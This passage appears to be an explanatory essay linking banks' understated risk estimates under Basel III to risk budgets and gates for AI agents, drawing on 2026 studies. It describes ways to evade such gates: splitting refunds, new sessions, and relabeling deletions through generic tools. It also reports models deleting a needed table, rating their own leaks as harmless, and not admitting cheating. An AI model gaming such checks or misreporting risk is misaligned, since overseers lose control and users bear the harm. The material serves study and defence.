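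Checking PDs against outcomes is slower. A bank with 100 borrowers whose reported PD is 0.06% and true PD is 0.53% will still see no defaults in nearly 60% of years. Supervisors examined models one at a time and did not see the interest rates that gave Behn and colleagues their best evidence. The European Central Bank responded in 2017 with more than 200 on-site examinations of banks' models. Supervisors can also require extra capital when they find a flawed model, a practice that Beyer and Kund study in *Severity over quantity*.

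Raising capital requirements without checking banks' risk models may backfire. *Rational blinders*, a theoretical paper, argues that stricter requirements can lead more banks to adopt optimistic models, because understating a risk then saves them more capital.

The final Basel III package, agreed in 2017, therefore restricts the models. It raises the lowest PD a bank may use for a company to 0.05%. This would have changed little for the safest German loans, whose average PD was already 0.06%. The package also stops banks from estimating losses given default on loans to large companies. When regulators set one parameter, banks may understate another instead. In three of the five years that Behn and colleagues studied, banks that could estimate only PDs understated them by more than banks that could also estimate other parameters.

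The broadest safeguard is the output floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give:

$$\mathrm{RWA} = \max\{\mathrm{RWA}_{\text{internal}},\; 0.725\times \mathrm{RWA}_{\text{standard}}\}.$$

For unsecured loans with a standard risk weight of 100%, the floor is €5.8 of capital per €100 lent. The German figures imply an average requirement of about €4.6 using the banks' own estimates of default probability, and about €8.1 using actual default rates. The floor would therefore have closed roughly a third of the gap.

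Because the floor applies to the total, it also lets high estimates on risky loans offset low ones on safe loans, much as a limit on average harm does. A bank with equal amounts in each of the four groups would need €6.5 on average by its own estimates. That is above the €5.8 floor, so the floor would have no effect, even though actual defaults would require €9.4.

In the EU's version, adopted in 2024, the floor also depends partly on the estimates it is meant to check. Until the end of 2032, a bank can give a company without an external credit rating a standard weight of 65% instead of 100% in the floor calculation if it estimates the company's probability of default at 0.5% or less. That lowers the floor for such loans to about €3.8.

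These rules are only partly in force in December 2026. Eurofi (2026), a European think tank on finance, reports that members of the Basel Committee have almost all adopted the output floor in their rules, but the largest jurisdictions differ:

| Jurisdiction | Status of the output floor |
|---|---|
| European Union | In force since 2025; 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030 |
| United Kingdom | Starts on January 1, 2027; fully phased in by 2030 |
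| United States | Not part of the March 2026 proposal |

At 55%, the floor for loans with the full standard weight is €4.4, which is too low to have raised the German average. The British dates come from KPMG's summary of the final rules. The American proposal would remove most internal models for credit risk, so there would be much less for a general floor to limit. CEPS (2026), a Brussels policy institute, argues that the proposal is therefore not a precedent for weakening the European floor, which some in the EU want to do.

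### What carries over to automated agents

An automated agent that estimates the risk of its own actions resembles these banks if a low estimate gives it more freedom to act and that freedom earns it more reward. Training could then favor estimates that are too low, even if the agent has no intent to deceive. The banks' record suggests checking these estimates most closely when the risk limit is tight, and comparing them with other decisions that depend on the same risk, as Behn and colleagues did with interest rates.

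A bank's owners nearly always profit from holding less capital, but an agent gains from a low estimate of risk only if its training or task rewards the extra freedom. Comparing agents' estimates may also reveal less than comparing banks' estimates, because copies of one model are likely to share the same errors.

An agent can be much easier to test than a bank. German banks created a comparison by accident when they reported some default probabilities that counted toward their capital requirements and others that didn't. A designer can create one deliberately by asking an agent to estimate the risk of the same actions twice, once after telling it that the answer will set its limit and once after telling it that the answer won't.

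## AI agents that spend a risk budget while they work

Regulators let banks estimate the risks that set their capital requirements, and the estimates came out too low. Designers of AI agents can still decide which choices about risk to leave to the agent. An agent that issues refunds or maintains a database could influence the total risk budget, how it is divided among actions, the estimate of each action's risk, or the fallback (what happens when an action doesn't fit the budget).

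*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) lets the agent decide only how to divide its risk budget. A contract modeled on insurance fixes the total budget, the pricing method and the fallback. When the agent proposes an action, a separate program called the gate either charges it to the budget or refuses it.

### A charge measured against a safe default

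The gate charges only for actions that change something outside the agent and that the agent can't freely reverse, such as a payment or an email. Internal reasoning costs nothing. Each charged action has a safe default, the least committing action that preserves the same intent. For sending an email, it is saving a draft, and for deleting a database table, it is logging the proposed deletion. The charge for action $a$ is its extra risk compared with the safe default $a^0$:

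$$c_t(a) = \rho_t(L^{a}) - \rho_t(L^{a^0}),$$

where $L^a$ is the final loss if the agent takes action $a$ at step $t$, and $\rho_t$ is a time-consistent measure of risk. A negative difference counts as zero, so the agent can't earn extra budget through unusually safe actions, as a language model can under a limit on average harm.

The contract fixes the safe default beforehand because the default affects the charge. If making a payment has a risk of 100 and the default, drafting it, has a risk of 5, the charge is 95. An operator who could change the default to paying half the amount, which has a risk of 50, would cut the charge to 50.

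Chen's standard choice for $\rho$ is the entropic risk measure, $\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}]$, which weights large losses heavily. With $\gamma = 0.005$ per dollar, a 1% chance of losing \$1,000 has an entropic risk of \$181, while a 0.1% chance of losing \$10,000 has an entropic risk of \$8,618, although the average loss is \$10 in both cases.

### Why splitting an action doesn't lower the charge

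An agent might divide a large refund into many small ones, each too small to attract a charge. To prevent this, Chen charges for cumulative exposure within a boundary, such as all the money promised to one customer over a certain period. Let $E_t$ be the exposure before step $t$, and let $\Phi(E)$ be the total charge for an exposure of $E$. Each action then costs the increase in $\Phi$, and the sum telescopes:

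$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(E_{t+1})-\Phi(E_t)\big] = \Phi(E_T)-\Phi(E_0).$$

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last levels of exposure matter.

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, tests this with $\Phi(E) = 1.5\max\{E-50,\,0\}$. The charge for a single \$500 refund is 675. If the agent issues ten \$50 coupons instead, the first adds no charge and the other nine add 75 each, for the same total. An earlier version of the rules exempted small payments individually, so the ten coupons incurred no charge.

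Equal total charges can still lead to different outcomes. With a budget of 500, the gate blocks the refund but would allow seven of the coupons, worth \$350. Chen therefore has the gate calculate the charge for a whole bundle before allowing any part of it. This works only if the gate can detect in advance that the coupons belong together.

### A budget over several actions

Exact charges are hard to compute, so the gate uses a cautious upper estimate $\bar c_t$. It allows an action only if $\bar c_t$ is at most the remaining budget $B_t$, and then subtracts $\bar c_t$ from the budget. Suppose the budget is 500, the estimates come from the formula above, and all the payments go to one customer.

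| Proposed action | Total paid if allowed | Charge | Decision | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$50 coupon | \$50 | 0 | Allow | 500 |
| \$100 refund | \$150 | 150 | Allow | 350 |
| \$200 refund | \$350 | 300 | Allow | 50 |
| \$60 refund | \$410 | 90 | Draft for human approval | 50 |
| \$30 refund | \$380 | 45 | Allow | 5 |

The agent pays out \$380 for a total charge of 495, exactly what one \$380 refund would have cost.

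The budget guarantee follows from the subtraction. Over the actions that the gate allows,

$$\sum_t \max\{c_t,0\} \;\le\; \sum_t \bar c_t \;=\; B_0 - B_{\text{end}} \;\le\; B_0 .$$

Only the first inequality can fail. If all the estimates are high enough at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, the guarantee holds with at least that probability. The budget falls by the estimated risk whether or not anything goes wrong, as the cave rover's limit does.

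That condition is hard to meet because the agent chooses the actions whose risk the gate has to estimate. Chen warns that standard calibration generally loses its guarantee when the agent's behavior depends on how much the gate deducts from the risk budget. An agent that learns from refusals could drift towards actions whose risk the gate underestimates.

Chen also presents the theorem as a result about accounting that does not guarantee better outcomes. An agent with no safer way to do its job may stop working, and charges may push another towards worse results elsewhere.

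### When the agent spends the budget

Each run has its own budget, so the agent can't take unlimited risk in any of them. But the guarantee limits only the total risk in a run, not when the agent takes it. A designer who allows 500 units of risk over 50 days may expect the agent to use about 10 a day, but it could use all 500 on the last day, when an error might do the most damage. A daily cap would prevent this but would also block some large actions that are worth the risk.

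In Chen's live experiment, three language models worked on a real database through the gate. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed. With a budget of 500, the gate blocked every harmful action in all 30 runs across two tasks. With a budget of 6,500, slightly more than the charge for deleting the table, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.4-mini each deleted it in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five. This shows that models can use the same budget differently, but it isn't evidence that they saved up their budget, because the task invited the deletion.

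The size of the total budget matters most when it is close to the cost of a single disaster. Chen also replayed 360 recorded runs under different budgets. Raising the budget by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, increased the average loss from \$227 to \$947. With no gate, the average loss was about \$1,075.

### Ways around the boundary

The proof about splitting covers only one boundary. Chen states that new sessions, relabeled actions and proxy agents can all escape it unless the contract links them. If each session starts with no exposure, ten sessions can issue one \$50 coupon each without using any of the risk budget, much as a planner can exceed its limit by resetting its budget. In a test of relabeling, a command to delete a table was sent through a general-purpose database tool. The gate counted 230 against a budget of 500, instead of 1,000, and allowed the command. A stricter version checks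 the command itself and counts it as a deletion.

Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds up exposure across all sessions and proxy agents under common control before calculating the charge, so the total is the same however the operator routes the actions. But the proof assumes that all of those sessions and agents can be identified, which is the hard part in practice.

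Unreadable commands create another loophole if the gate treats them as safe actions with no charge, because an unreliable model then looks cautious. In one experiment, about 36% of the commands from the model Kimi-K2.5 were invalid. Suppose a successful action is worth 20 to the operator, a failed command costs 10 in delays, and the average charge is 40. With each failure, the operator avoids the charge of 40 but loses 30 in missed value and delays, so a less reliable model is more profitable. Chen proposes sending each failed command to a human and charging a fee for it. A fee equal to the average charge removes the incentive, and setting it doesn't require knowing the other two amounts.

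Chen's strategic party is the operator, but an agent whose reward falls with each charge would have similar incentives.

### Charging for what happens

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, also share one budget across an agent's steps. Rules and a separate scoring model estimate the harm. Before each action, their system samples several possible results and takes a weighted average of the worst harm scores. This average must fit within the remaining budget, but the system then subtracts only the harm score of the result that occurs.

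The difference from Chen's method can be large. Suppose an action usually scores 2 but has a 5% chance of scoring 40, the budget is 50, and both systems estimate the action's tail risk at 40. Chen's gate subtracts 40 and allows the action once. Pan and colleagues' system subtracts only 2 each time the action goes well, so the agent can take it up to six times. Over six attempts, the chance of at least one bad result is 26%. The budget still prevents the agent from repeating the action after a bad result.

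In tests with Llama3-70B, the system cut the success rate of direct attacks on the agent's instructions from 88% to 44%, and of indirect attacks from 46% to 14%. These tests measure resistance to attackers and don't show how an agent divides its budget when nobody is attacking it.

### Proposing a division inside an enforced total

A language model can also propose the division explicitly. Wadayama (2026), in *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels*, does this for radio transmission, where the budget is power, not risk. The model reads an instruction in plain language and gives each channel a weight $w_i$. A conventional optimizer then sets the powers $P_i$ to maximize the weighted sum of the information $I_i$ that the channels carry:

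$$\max_{P}\;\sum_i w_i I_i(P_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i P_i \le P_{\text{total}} .$$

If an optimizer step pushes the sum of the powers above the allowed total, a projection scales every channel down by the same factor. With a total of 40, powers of 30 and 20 become 24 and 16. The language model never sets the powers directly, so even a nonsensical answer from it can't break the limit.

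The projection protects the total but not any particular channel. One of Wadayama's test instructions was to shut down the three weakest channels. If a weak channel carried emergency calls, the designer would have to guarantee it a minimum separately.

The model may also propose a new total, which the system restricts to a preset range. In a test that asked it to save power, the model cut the total from 40 to about 18. The system moves only halfway towards each proposal, which reduces the effect of occasional errors. But five requests in a row for the maximum move the total 97% of the way there, so only the top of the range limits how far persistent errors can raise it.

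When the model fails to answer properly, the system keeps using the last valid settings. That is a reasonable fallback for a radio, but safety budget settings from a calm period could be too loose after conditions change.

### Certifying a guardrail on fresh data

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses an optimizer to write the prompt for a guardrail, a language model that blocks or allows each request. The user sets the highest acceptable share of missed attacks, $\alpha$, and the optimizer looks for a prompt that allows as many harmless requests as possible within that limit.

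In the simpler of two methods, the optimizer writes $N$ prompts using training data. The method then tests them on separate data and calculates an upper confidence bound on each prompt's missed-attack rate. To allow for the number of candidates, it divides the permitted error probability $\delta$ by $N$. If a prompt misses none of $m$ attacks, the bound is

$$1-\Big(\frac{\delta}{N}\Big)^{1/m}.$$

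With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, a single prompt must get through 59 test attacks without a miss to pass. The requirement rises to 117 attacks per prompt when there are 20 prompts and 194 when there are 1,000, so it grows much more slowly than the number of prompts. Among the prompts that pass, the method picks the one that allows the largest number of harmless requests. If none passes, it returns no prompt.

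The other method rewrites prompts in response to test results. To keep the optimizer from overfitting the test data, it reveals only limited or rounded results and ends the search when it can't safely reveal more.

In Jawad and colleagues' experiments on four datasets, the chosen prompts stayed within the limit on new data. The guarantee assumes that future attacks resemble the test attacks, but real attackers can look for attacks the guardrail misses and repeat them. The guarantee also covers only the average, so the missed attacks could all be of one kind, such as attempts to extract medical records.

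The four designs assign control as follows.

| Design | Total | Division | Measurement | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Contract | Agent, through its proposals | Gate | Contract |
| Pan and colleagues | Designer | Agent, through its proposals | Rules and a separate model | Designer |
| Wadayama | Language model, within a preset range | Language model and optimizer | Direct calculation of power | Last valid settings |
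| Jawad and colleagues | User | Optimizer, through the prompt | Separate test data | No prompt |

None of them relies on the agent's own estimate of its risk.

### Whether models judge their own risk fairly

There is good reason for that caution. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten language models to rate the same actions in a fresh conversation and as a follow-up to the models' own work. The models often rated the risk lower in the follow-up. In one setting, they were also five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. In extreme cases, a model rated a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but at 0 after leaking them itself, so a gate that used the second rating would have deducted nothing from the risk budget.

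The bias was strongest for actions that the model had just generated, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce it. Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect. Developers who test a monitor on other models' actions can therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own actions.

Models also overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), models reviewed their own solutions to 100 programming tasks.

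| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A gate that relied on the first model's predictions would count 2.7 expected failures in ten tasks, when about 6.5 would fail. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions alike, so it did not help distinguish them. These models are no longer the newest, but *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) also found that confidence generally exceeded accuracy in all eight models it tested on physical tasks.

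Language models can do better when they judge other systems from a track record. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), they predicted agents' success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks from other agents' results. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average. Predicting an overall success rate is easier than judging one unfamiliar action, but the result supports using a separate estimator with access to past outcomes.

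The context of a task can also distort a model's judgment of its surroundings. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines cases where models reached real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulated, and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Copies of one model that were shown the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognize a real system. Newer models took harmful actions less often in a simulated version of one incident, but still at a concerning rate. The model's reasoning in the original incident would also have misled some of the monitors that Anthropic tested afterwards. A separate risk estimator should therefore not accept the agent's explanation without checking it.

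Asking agents afterwards what they did is no substitute. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in its 2026 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models did not consistently admit attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. Anthropic's simulation also showed that models differ in how often they take harmful actions, so charges calibrated for one model may be too low for another.

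Neither Anthropic's assessment nor the UK AISI's cheating experiments examine how an agent divides a risk budget. The closest study of budgeting, *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers resources such as computation, not risk. At each step, five leading models had to predict how much more they would need and warn when they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between general ability and budget awareness.

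*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) comes closer to testing how an agent divides a budget. In one task, models rate the risk of a simulated market and then divide a portfolio among assets of low, medium and high volatility. Recording the rating and the decision separately matters for safety budgets too, because an agent can take too much risk either by underestimating it or by knowingly accepting it. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use risky add-ons, has a category for agents that report a danger and go ahead anyway. A more accurate risk estimate would help those agents only if a gate outside their control acted on it.
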